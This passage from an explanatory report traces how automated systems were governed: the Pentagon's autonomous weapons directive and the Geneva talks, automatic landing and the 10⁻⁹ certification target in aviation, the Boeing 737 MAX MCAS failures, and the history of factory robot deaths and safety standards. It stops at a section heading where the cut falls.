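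The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person need not approve every shot. A captain who activates Auto-Special after studying the traffic around the ship may have exercised appropriate judgment before any missile appeared. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the phrase has no agreed definition. It also reports that American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances. That reasoning has some merit, since a ship with five seconds' warning and a drone flying slowly over a city need different kinds of control. But such a flexible phrase makes it hard to show that any particular weapon breaks the rule.

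The testing duties are more concrete. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt to it. If the weapon can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or prompt for more instructions. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand and must show what the system is doing. Such controls would have helped the crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries. Developers must also follow MIL-STD-882E, the successor to the Air Force's missile safety rules, and retest the weapon when its software or operating environment changes.

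New autonomous weapons need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must agree, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the same officials must agree, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or intended operating environment requires a new review. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal review within it.

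Several kinds of weapon do not need this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- certain non-lethal weapons that act on objects without physical force, such as jammers

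The directive does not apply to mines or cyberweapons. Its exemption for local defence covers the usual work of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, so the weapons with the best-documented failures are exempt from the review that later designs must pass, although the testing duties still apply. The Pentagon's decades of experience with these weapons are a reasonable argument for the exemption, but Patriot also had years of testing behind it before its failures in 2003.

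Even some officers did not know what the policy allowed. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes an army colonel in charge of developing counter-drone technology. He believed the policy barred him from using autonomy for a purpose that it expressly exempted from senior review.

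The 2023 revision was partly a response to this confusion. Breaking Defense reported that the document grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart, a working group to guide applicants and the department's ethical principles for AI, but imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who wrote about aircraft carriers and AI, was by then a Pentagon official. During the rewriting, he told Breaking Defense that the basic approach was still sound.

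### A rule under revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

The memorandum could influence the revision in two opposing ways. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and calls for faster adoption, which could mean lighter reviews. It also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system.

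Outside analysts want clearer definitions. Just Security's article gives the example of a commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the commander still selected the targets, and therefore whether the weapon is semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. A weapon's category can also depend on policy alone. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides on each strike.

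Another proposal would extend the rule from weapons to the software that directs them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a program that combines sensor data, chooses targets and assigns drones to them makes the lethal decision, and the drone only carries it out. Aegis supports this argument because its missiles never made that decision. The change would bring far more software under review while the Pentagon is trying to move faster. The definitions also came up in the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

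The department that applies the rule is also under pressure to buy more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new headquarters for drones and robots is due to start work by 1 October 2027. Vincent (2026) also reports, in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued guidance in November 2026 to speed up approval of weapons that shoot down drones. Small drones can arrive in large numbers with little warning, so the old case for automatic air defence applies to them. But they often fly over places with far more bystanders than there are on the open sea.

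### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that for years they lacked a common definition. In March 2026 the draft under discussion called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to Al-Monitor (2026). This wording is close to the Pentagon's.

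Government experts agreed on a text in September. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that the text defined the weapons and affirmed the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had weakened it and that it did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people.

The treaty's members then met in November to decide whether to negotiate binding rules. The International Committee of the Red Cross had urged them to start in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), because the weapons were already spreading and their users would often not know whom or where the weapons would hit. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open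 to them. But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and the United States preferred voluntary norms.

On the last night, states bargained mostly over verbs. In a critical account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the majority first gave up a guaranteed treaty and proposed only to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected to this too. By 3:30 a.m. on 21 November, states had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the prohibitions. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided called this a significant step forward, which is fair only compared with the previous twelve years.

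### Judging their own weapons

The United States had a public policy on autonomous weapons more than a decade before these negotiations stalled. Ariel Conn, who teaches computing ethics and has led projects on military AI standards, argues in *The Role of "Everyone Else" in the International Effort Toward Responsible AI* (2025) that some of the strongest efforts to use AI responsibly are military, because armed forces need their weapons to work and are unusually cautious about new ones. The directive supports her in part, since it covers a weapon's whole life, names the officials who must approve the weapon and requires a new review when the software changes substantially. But the Army sent Patriot to war with a classification problem that tests had already revealed, which casts doubt on the claim that armed forces are unusually cautious.

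Critics argue that the military decides for itself what counts as appropriate. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. The people who test and approve a weapon belong to the department that wants it. Outsiders can read the rule but cannot see how the department applies it. DefenseScoop (2023) asked for months about the reviews after the 2023 update, but the Pentagon stayed quiet.

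Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew how a weapon selects targets could learn to deceive it. But publishing the number of weapons reviewed, approved and rejected would reveal very little. Even the NSA's evaluation centre published a list of the computers that had passed.

The rule has spread mainly among governments. Conn notes that NATO and many individual countries built on the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. She urges civilian developers to borrow military practices, such as checking at each stage of development that people can use the system. But there is little sign that any civilian industry has adopted the standard of appropriate human judgment.

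Civilians gained more from the Navy's response to the Vincennes shootdown. The Navy funded years of research on how teams make decisions under stress, and some of the psychologists involved later helped create TeamSTEPPS, a training programme for hospital staff that the Defense Department and a federal health agency released in 2006.

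## Automatic flight in airliners

The Pentagon approves its own autonomous weapons, but an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an outside regulator has certified it. The British government funded the research that brought automatic landing to airliners, partly to help its nuclear bombers. A civilian airline then had to convince a regulator that the equipment was safe enough for paying passengers. Regulators still use the numerical targets they set in those years, although they have never suited software well.

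### Landing in fog

During the Second World War, bombers returning to Britain sometimes found every airfield covered in fog, and crews died trying to land. Radio beams could guide an aircraft down to about 200 feet, but below that the pilot had to see the runway. In 1945 and 1946 the government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) to solve this problem for the air force, the navy and civil aviation. Taylor (1945) explained in *Automatic Blind Landing* that the new Instrument Landing System, a standard set of radio beams, should ease the problem for several years. The unit could therefore give priority to the next major step, fully automatic landing.

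Charnley (2010), in *Blind Landing*, a paper from 1959 that has since gone online, describes the unit's single-channel system, which he oversaw as superintendent. A landing went roughly like this:

1. The autopilot followed the radio beams towards the runway.
2. Near the ground, it steered by the magnetic field of cables laid along both sides of the runway.
3. A radio altimeter, which bounces radio waves off the ground, measured height to within about two feet. At around 50 feet the autopilot raised the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare, and the throttles closed.
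4. Just before touchdown, the autopilot straightened the aircraft if it had been pointing into a crosswind.

BLEU demonstrated the system on a small aircraft in July 1950 and had made over 2,000 automatic landings by October 1958. By then, military demand had made the work more urgent. In *The night London Airport was mine*, one of the unit's test pilots recalls that Vulcan bombers would have had to disperse to airfields around the country under nuclear attack, whatever the weather. The RAF accepted the Vulcan's system for service in 1961. The RAF may therefore have been the first to deploy automatic landing, although acceptance doesn't establish that it used the system regularly.

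British European Airways (BEA) also had commercial reasons to want automatic landing. Fog could close Heathrow, its home airport, for days, and the airline had had several accidents during approaches in poor visibility. In 1959 it ordered an automatic landing system for its new Trident airliner. Many airports had no room for the cables, but better radio antennas soon made them unnecessary.

On 10 June 1965 a Trident from Paris landed at Heathrow with 80 passengers. The trade journal item *Ear-to-ground* (1965) describes this as an "Autoflare" landing, which the regulator had approved a week earlier. In this mode the autopilot controlled the flare while a pilot who could see the runway steered. Histories often call it the first automatic landing in passenger service, although BEA automated the rest of the landing later, in stages. The Trident did not qualify for landings in thick fog until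 1972. By 1980 Tridents had made more than 50,000 automatic landings in service.

### One accident in ten million landings

Until 1961 BLEU's systems had only one channel, so a single fault close to the ground could cause a crash. That risk was reasonable for a bomber crew escaping a nuclear attack, but not for airline passengers, who could wait for the fog to clear. BLEU, the airlines, the manufacturers and the Air Registration Board (the regulator) worked out that automatic landing should cause no more than one accident in ten million landings.

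Flight tests could not prove that the system met the target, because BLEU would have needed about 30 million landings without an accident to be 95 per cent confident. Engineers instead measured how often the parts failed and calculated how often the failures would coincide.

The Trident's autopilot used three channels. To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that each channel fails once in 1,000 hours, the critical part of a landing lasts 30 seconds, and losing the autopilot during that part in thick fog always causes a crash. A given channel then fails during the critical part of 1 landing in 120,000.

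- **One channel:** a crash in 1 landing out of 120,000, about 80 times the permitted rate.
- **Two channels:** if they disagree, the system cannot tell which is right, so it disconnects and leaves the landing to the pilot. This happens in about 1 landing out of 60,000 and is safe only if the pilot can see.
- **Three channels:** the two that agree outvote the third and continue. The system fails only if two channels fail in the same 30 seconds, which has a probability of 3 × (1/120,000)², or about 1 in 4.8 billion.

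As with the Atlas silos, a shared part would have ruined this result, so the Trident's channels had no parts in common. But healthy channels never agree exactly, so the early equipment kept disconnecting when nothing was wrong. Engineers fixed this by building a little slack into the switches that compared the channels.

American officials had preferred to give pilots better instruments and leave them in control. In 1961 the Federal Aviation Agency, as the FAA was then called, sent an airliner to Britain to try BLEU's system, and the results persuaded the agency to favor full automation. The RAF also obtained a three-channel system for its Belfast freighter, so redundancy was not limited to airlines.

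### One in a billion

The best-known number in aviation safety comes from Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) recounts how the British regulator derived it in the 1960s:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10 per cent of them, so the limit for all system failures together should be 10⁻⁷.
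3. An airliner was assumed to have no more than 100 failure conditions that could destroy it. Dividing the limit equally gives 10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion flight hours for each condition.

The 10 per cent was a rough estimate, and the regulator assumed 100 because adding up every hazard on a real aircraft was impractical. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) brought the method to the United States. Aircraft systems had become so complex that engineers could not always judge the effects of a failure from conventional analysis, tests and past experience.

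The current limits depend on how bad the outcome would be:

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| **Major** | Significantly smaller safety margins | 10⁻⁵ |
| **Hazardous** | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ |
| **Catastrophic** | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

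A limit of one in a billion per flight hour still allows for losses across a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 90 million hours in total. Over that time, a single failure condition at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of destroying one of them. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would lose about nine aircraft.

The FAA does not treat the 10⁻⁹ figure as an accident target or rely on it alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Some dangerous faults stay hidden until a second one occurs, so manufacturers must also limit how long a fault can go unnoticed. Under MIL-STD-882, a senior official can accept a high risk, but a manufacturer cannot accept a catastrophic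 one under the airliner rule.

The number has since spread to new kinds of aircraft. Vertical, an aviation magazine, reported that Europe's regulator planned to apply it to electric air taxis flying over crowded areas.

### Why software does not fit

These calculations work for parts that wear out, because engineers can count the failures. Software does not wear out, and its faults are present from the start but cause failures only when particular inputs trigger them. Three channels running the same program will make the same mistake, so the vote will not detect it.

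Testing cannot show that software is reliable enough for an airliner. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Ten copies running continuously would take about 114,000 years, on average, to produce one failure, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.

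Removing bugs as they appear is no quicker. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one experimental program and estimated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the last one would take 340,000 years. They also doubted that separately written programs would fail independently, which would undermine the remedy of giving each channel different software. The one favourable case they found was a system that receives inputs very rarely, unlike flight controls, which process ten or more every second. If a system had one input a month and each took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough.

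Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

Regulators therefore look at how engineers developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178, which the American industry body RTCA first published in 1982 and last revised in 2011. It sets no failure rate. Engineers must write down what the software should do, trace each requirement to the code and the tests, control every change and keep records of their checks. The amount of work depends on the worst thing a fault could cause:

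| Level | Worst effect of a fault | How thoroughly tests must exercise the code |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Catastrophic | Each condition must be shown to affect the decision it belongs to |
| **B** | Hazardous | Every decision must go both ways |
| **C** | Major | Every statement must run |
| **D** | Minor | No set coverage |
| **E** | None | DO-178 makes no demands |

Suppose a program allows reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Level A requires at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled. The last two show that either condition, when false, blocks reverse thrust by itself. The higher levels also require someone other than the programmer to do many of the checks.

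No formula converts DO-178's level A into a rate of one failure in a billion hours. The good safety record of airliners is the best evidence that the approach works, but we can't tell from it how much the standard contributed. DO-178 is also mainly a way to check that software meets its requirements, so engineers who misunderstand what an aircraft needs can follow the standard carefully and still build something dangerous.

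Outsiders can read the FAA's circulars free of charge. RTCA sells DO-178, so anyone can read that too, for a price.

### Public crashes and private confessions

Airlines also learn from accidents and near misses. Under international rules dating from 1951, the country where an accident happens normally leads the investigation, which aims to prevent another accident rather than assign blame. Investigators usually publish their findings. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board recommends changes but cannot impose them, and the law keeps its official conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

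Near misses are harder to learn from because the people who know about them may be punished for reporting them. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

The FAA responded by offering limited immunity to people who reported their errors. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over licences, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details, then shares what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the immunity does not cover accidents or crimes.

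Airlines had good reasons to accept both practices. Leveson notes that after the war civil aviation was trying to persuade a sceptical public to fly, and a crash at one airline could frighten another's customers. Airlines also used the same aircraft and airports, so they could all learn from one company's mistake. They could not have hidden a crash anyway, and the limits on blame and punishment made it less risky to be frank. An air force at war has more reason to hide its failures from an enemy.

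O'Connor, a former Air Force flight test engineer, wrote in an op-ed that some groups were building databases of AI incidents modeled on aviation's. He also observed that AI failures had so far rarely killed anyone, which helps explain why software companies tolerate more risk than flight testers do.

Even in aviation, equipment with a known defect can stay in service. A baggage door failed on a DC-10 near Windsor, Ontario, in 1972, and the same weakness caused a fatal crash near Paris in 1974. Leveson writes that when the FAA's administrator was asked afterwards how he could still consider the door safe, he replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

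### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner that first flew in the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors to measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

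The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what happened to a Lion Air aircraft in Indonesia in October 2018. A mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor, and on the next flight it gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, which allowed them to land safely. The captain reported several warnings but did not mention that the crew had cut the power.

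The following day, another crew counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the crash did not mention MCAS, nor did the FAA's emergency order the next day. Boeing named the system in a message to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

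Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. That classification permitted a failure rate 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic failure and allowed the system to rely on a single sensor. The rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented this design, but it applies only to failures that engineers classify as catastrophic. The committee blamed faulty assumptions about pilots' response times, among other causes.

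The FAA might have challenged the assumption if it had understood MCAS better. The agency delegates much certification work to manufacturers, whose employees know the design and are supposed to act on the FAA's behalf. In 2013 a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as new could mean "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, but still call it MCAS inside the company. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan. Boeing was also trying to spare airlines the cost of retraining their 737 pilots in simulators.

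Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told regulators and customers about MCAS by name and described it as new. MCAS was also technically part of Speed Trim. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that the committee's Republicans called the Democratic staff's report "partisan".

But an international panel commissioned by the FAA had already reached similar conclusions. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel found that the agency knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification plans properly, and that Boeing's certification staff faced "undue pressures". AVweb's *Review Panel* quotes the panel's view that delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is adequately involved. The FAA had received information about MCAS, but in fragments sent to different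 groups, so nobody saw the whole design.

Congress tightened the certification law in 2020. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out one of Congress's instructions by emphasising that manufacturers must document failure modes and the pilot response times they assume.

### The tanker's version

Boeing had already built a safer MCAS for the KC-46, a U.S. Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. The tanker needs such a system because its balance changes as it moves and unloads fuel. The published accounts show these differences from the original MAX:

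| | KC-46 tanker | Original 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensors** | Compares two | Used one |
| **Pilot pulls on the controls** | MCAS disengages | MCAS stayed active |
| **Nose-down force** | Limited to keep the pilot in control | Lacked the same limit |
| **After an activation** | Pilot's inputs take priority | MCAS could reset and activate again |

The Air Force gave Air Force Magazine details of the sensors and the pilot's override in March 2019. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported a similar account from an Air Force procurement chief. CNN (2019) described the limit on nose-down force and noted that Boeing's fix made the MAX more like the tanker, by using both sensors and making MCAS push less often and with less force.

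These accounts show that Boeing knew how to build a version with better protection before the MAX entered service. They are weaker evidence that a military customer gets a safer product. Although the same company built both versions, the aircraft were different, and Boeing told CNN that their size was one reason for the different designs. None of the accounts establishes that the Air Force asked for the second sensor.

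The international panel thought the differences from the tanker were important enough that Boeing should have clearly pointed them out to the FAA's technical staff. Little information seems to have passed from the 737 MAX to the tanker program either. After the crashes, the Air Force said its tanker office had no insight into the 737 MAX or the lessons learned from it.

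## Factory robots

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961 without needing any approval comparable to the regulator's certificate an airliner needs before it can carry passengers. Private companies funded, built and used the robot. The American robot industry then took about 25 years to publish a safety standard, and by that time robots had killed at least six people.

### The Unimate

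In 1954, the American engineer George Devol applied for a patent on a machine that could pick things up and put them down. Two years later he met Joseph Engelberger, an engineer and entrepreneur, at a cocktail party, and they went into business together. Their company, Unimation, spent $5 million developing the Unimate and sold the first one for $25,000, according to Assembly's *Happy 'Big 5-0' Robot!* (2011). At that price, it would have had to sell 200 robots to bring in $5 million.

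The Henry Ford's museum record, *Robot, First Unimate Robot Ever Installed on an Assembly Line, 1961*, places the machine at a GM plant in Trenton, New Jersey. The robot lifted red-hot door handles, gearshift knobs and other car parts out of a die-casting press and dropped them into cooling liquid. Smithsonian magazine's *How Robots Left the Lab and Started Helping Humans* explains that Engelberger looked for jobs that were harmful to people, partly because he expected manufacturers to resist the idea of robots. Three years after the first installation, GM ordered 66 Unimates for a new plant in Ohio.

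Programming a Unimate took about an hour. An operator moved the arm through the task one position at a time, and the robot stored the positions on a magnetic drum and then repeated them. Kawasaki Robotics' *Kawasaki Robot Story* (2024) calls this method "teaching and playback". The robot made the same movements even if somebody was in the way, and people who taught or repaired such robots often had to stand within reach of the arm. According to CDC's *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, surveys in Japan and Sweden later found that the largest share of robot injuries happened during programming or repair.

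### The Air Force and numerical control

In the same years, the U.S. Air Force was paying for a different kind of factory automation. Machine tools cut metal into parts, and skilled machinists traditionally guided them by hand. In 1946 and 1947, General Electric developed "record playback", in which the tool recorded a machinist's movements and repeated them, much as the Unimate later did. The Air Force instead backed numerical control, which it began developing with MIT in 1949. A programmer describes the shape of the part mathematically, and a computer or other controller turns the description into cutting instructions, so no machinist has to demonstrate the work.

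The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control won for reasons other than being better or cheaper. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, but the Air Force created a market for them. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* puts the military's spending on development alone at $62 million, more than twelve times what Unimation spent on its robot. Managers also liked numerical control because it took control of the work away from machinists. On this account, the Air Force chose the design with little concern for cost, and the rest of industry inherited it.

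*David F. Noble* (2011), an obituary in the journal *Technology and Culture*, describes how sharply the book divided reviewers. Merritt Roe Smith admired it but thought Noble had neglected economic explanations. Kuttner, who ran a tool company, wrote in an exchange with Fallows in the New York Review of Books that aerospace firms had fewer than 10 per cent of the numerically controlled machines in use. He agreed that those firms had separated programming from cutting, but thought small workshops used the same technology in ways that added to workers' skills. If he was right, the Air Force's choice of design did not determine how firms outside aerospace organised the work.

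The Unimate partly supports Noble, because it shows that playback could succeed commercially when sold to a car maker. But moving a door handle from a press to a tank requires far less precision than cutting an aircraft part, so the Air Force may have had good technical reasons to want something other than playback. Noble was also writing about control over work, not accidents, and the safety rules for robots came from elsewhere.

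### Williams, Urada and a third death

Robots injured people before they killed anyone. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) cites a Swedish figure of one accident for every 40 robots in 1977. That year, a researcher named Sugimoto presented draft safety requirements for robots at a symposium in Tokyo.

Robert Williams, aged 25, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan, where one-ton carts with mechanical arms fetched castings from tall storage racks. In January 1979 he climbed to the third level of the racks to deal with a problem. Accounts differ on whether the system was miscounting its stock or working too slowly. A cart struck him from behind and killed him, and his colleagues found him half an hour later. The system had a lock-out to keep it switched off while somebody worked on it, but Litton,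 its maker, said Ford had let Williams in without using it. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, his family said the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise.

Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died in July 1981 at a Kawasaki plant in Akashi, Japan. He was checking a faulty robot that Kawasaki had built under licence from Unimation. Opening the barrier around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada jumped over the barrier. He then reportedly switched the robot on by accident, according to IFLScience's *The First Person Ever Killed By A Robot Died 45 Years Ago*. It pinned him against another machine, and his colleagues did not know how to stop it. Officials did not make the death public until December. The plant removed the robot and put fences as tall as a man around its other two robots.

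In July 1984 a die-cast operator at a small Michigan company walked or climbed within reach of a working robot, probably to clean up scrap metal. The safety rail had an interlocked gate but left gaps of 32 and 19 inches at its ends. The back of the robot pinned him against a steel pole that the company had installed to stop the arm if it went out of control. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. A colleague found him only after noticing that an air hose had been hissing for 10 to 15 minutes. The operator died five days later. The company then replaced the rail with a fence.

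The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, called this the first documented robot death in the United States. Yet a jury had awarded Williams's family $10 million a year earlier. NIOSH may not have heard of the case, or may not have counted Ford's storage system as a robot. The industry defined a robot as a reprogrammable manipulator that could do a variety of tasks, and Ford's carts did only one.

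### Fences and interlocks

The rule that followed was to keep people away from moving robots. NIOSH's *Preventing the Injury of Workers by Robots* (1984), an alert it issued five months after the Michigan accident, recommended several safeguards that work together. The three deaths, and another in Japan, show why a fence alone is not enough:

| Safeguard | How it works | Accident it might have prevented |
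|---|---|---|
| **Fence with an interlocked gate** | Opening the gate stops the robot | The Michigan operator's, because the rail had gaps |
| **Light curtain or floor sensor** | Stops the robot if somebody gets past the fence another way | Urada's, because he jumped over the barrier |
| **Power-down and lock-out** | Keeps the robot off until the worker has left | Williams's, and that of a Japanese worker who died when a colleague started a welding robot |
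| **Reduced speed** | Gives people who must work near a moving robot time to react | Injuries during programming |

NIOSH also recommended instruments that let workers diagnose faults from outside the fence. If somebody had to go inside, a second worker should stand ready to switch the robot off.

Sanderson and colleagues reported that some European countries were using less fencing, to avoid giving workers a false sense of security. All five victims they studied were trained and experienced, and had entered the robot's work area to fix something themselves.

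### From R15.06 to ISO 10218

The Robotic Industries Association, a trade body, wrote the American safety standard, R15.06. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) dates the standard to 1982, but the association still had only a confidential draft in 1984, and the first edition is usually dated to 1986. The draft said that safeguards should match the danger. Sanderson and colleagues explained that chains and painted lines only warn people, while a more dangerous robot might need a six-foot fence. The draft also required a slow speed on every robot that could move dangerously, although nobody had yet determined by experiment what speed was safe.

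The 1999 edition added a structured method for assessing hazards, and the 2012 edition adopted the international standard, ISO 10218. Part 1, which is for robot manufacturers, dates from 2006, and Part 2, which covers installing robots in workplaces, dates from 2011, according to Rocking Robots' *ANSI and A3 publish revised R15.06 industrial robot safety standard*. Both parts changed substantially in 2025, after nearly eight years of work. OEM Magazine (2025) reports that the revision added cybersecurity requirements and spelled out requirements for safety-related controls that earlier editions had only implied. The American version grew from 162 pages to 374.

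| Event | Year | Years after the first Unimate |
|---|---|---|
| **First known death** | 1979 | 18 |
| **First edition of R15.06** | 1986 | 25 |
| **ISO 10218, Part 1** | 2006 | 45 |
| **Revised ISO 10218** | 2025 | 64 |

The delay looks worse than it was, because robots were rare for much of that time. Their use in America increased mainly from the late 1970s, less than a decade before the first standard, and the CDC estimated that American workplaces had only 6,200 industrial robots in 1982. The Air Force, however, had a safety specification within a few years of deploying its first long-range missiles, and it had far fewer missiles than industry had robots by the time of R15.06.

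The robot standards are available to anyone willing to buy them, and they cover only factory robots. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists military and space robots among the kinds that the standard does not cover, although their makers can borrow its principles.

### Working without a fence

Some newer robots share a workspace with people, for example by holding a part while a worker fastens it. Their designers can't rely on a fence, so they limit how the robot moves. They use two main methods, which they can combine.

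The first method is to keep a safe distance that changes as people move. Sensors track the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops before they can touch. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves towards the person at 1 metre a second, and the robot needs half a second to react and stop. The gap between them could shrink by 1.3 metres in that time, so the robot must begin to stop while the person is at least 1.3 metres away. A slower robot, or one with better brakes, can work closer to people.

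The second method allows contact but limits the force. A simple model treats the part of the body that the robot hits as a spring with stiffness k. If the robot has an effective mass m and speed v, the energy of the collision (½mv²) goes into compressing the spring, which stores F²/2k at the peak force F. Setting the two equal gives:

F = v√(mk)

With invented values of 10 kilograms for m and 25,000 newtons per metre for k, a robot moving at 1 metre a second would hit with a force of 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. At a quarter of the speed, the force would be 125 newtons. Cutting the arm's mass to a quarter would only halve the force, so slowing the robot is usually the easier way to make it safe, though it also makes the robot less productive.

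This formula covers impacts but not crushing. The Michigan robot killed a man by continuing to press on him after it had stalled, so a robot also needs a limit on sustained pressure and a way to release a trapped person. By the mid-1980s, one American manufacturer had built a system that reversed the arm when it met an unexpected obstruction.

The detailed limits for such robots used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, until the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated it. Wiley Industry News (2025) reports that the revision also replaced the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". The new term is more accurate, since even a slow, weak arm is dangerous if it is holding a knife.

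### Counting the deaths

The best American figures come from *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), which found 41 deaths in 26 years. In 32 of them a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, and at least 24 happened during maintenance, often while workers were clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. All 41 were in private industry, although the data also covered public employers. Only seven involved mobile robots, which will matter more as machines such as driverless mining trucks spread.

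Layne searched short accident descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless", and he thought he had probably missed some cases. An earlier NIOSH count, reported by EHS Today, found 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015. That is 20 more than Layne found over a longer period, perhaps because the earlier count used a looser definition of "robot-related". Neither count measures the risk per robot or per hour of work. Deaths stayed roughly level, with 19 in the first half of Layne's period and 22 in the second. Robots became much more common over that time, so each one probably became less deadly, though the fences may not be the only reason.

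Injuries are more common. Suresh and colleagues found 1,076 robot-related compensation claims in Ohio between 2001 and 2020, and the annual number fell by 51 per cent over that period. They classed about three-quarters of the claims as involving collaborative applications. That category included ordinary jobs such as welding and handling materials, and a fifth of all the claims were for strains and similar injuries rather than collisions, so the high share is not evidence that robots without fences are more dangerous.

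### Who changed the rules

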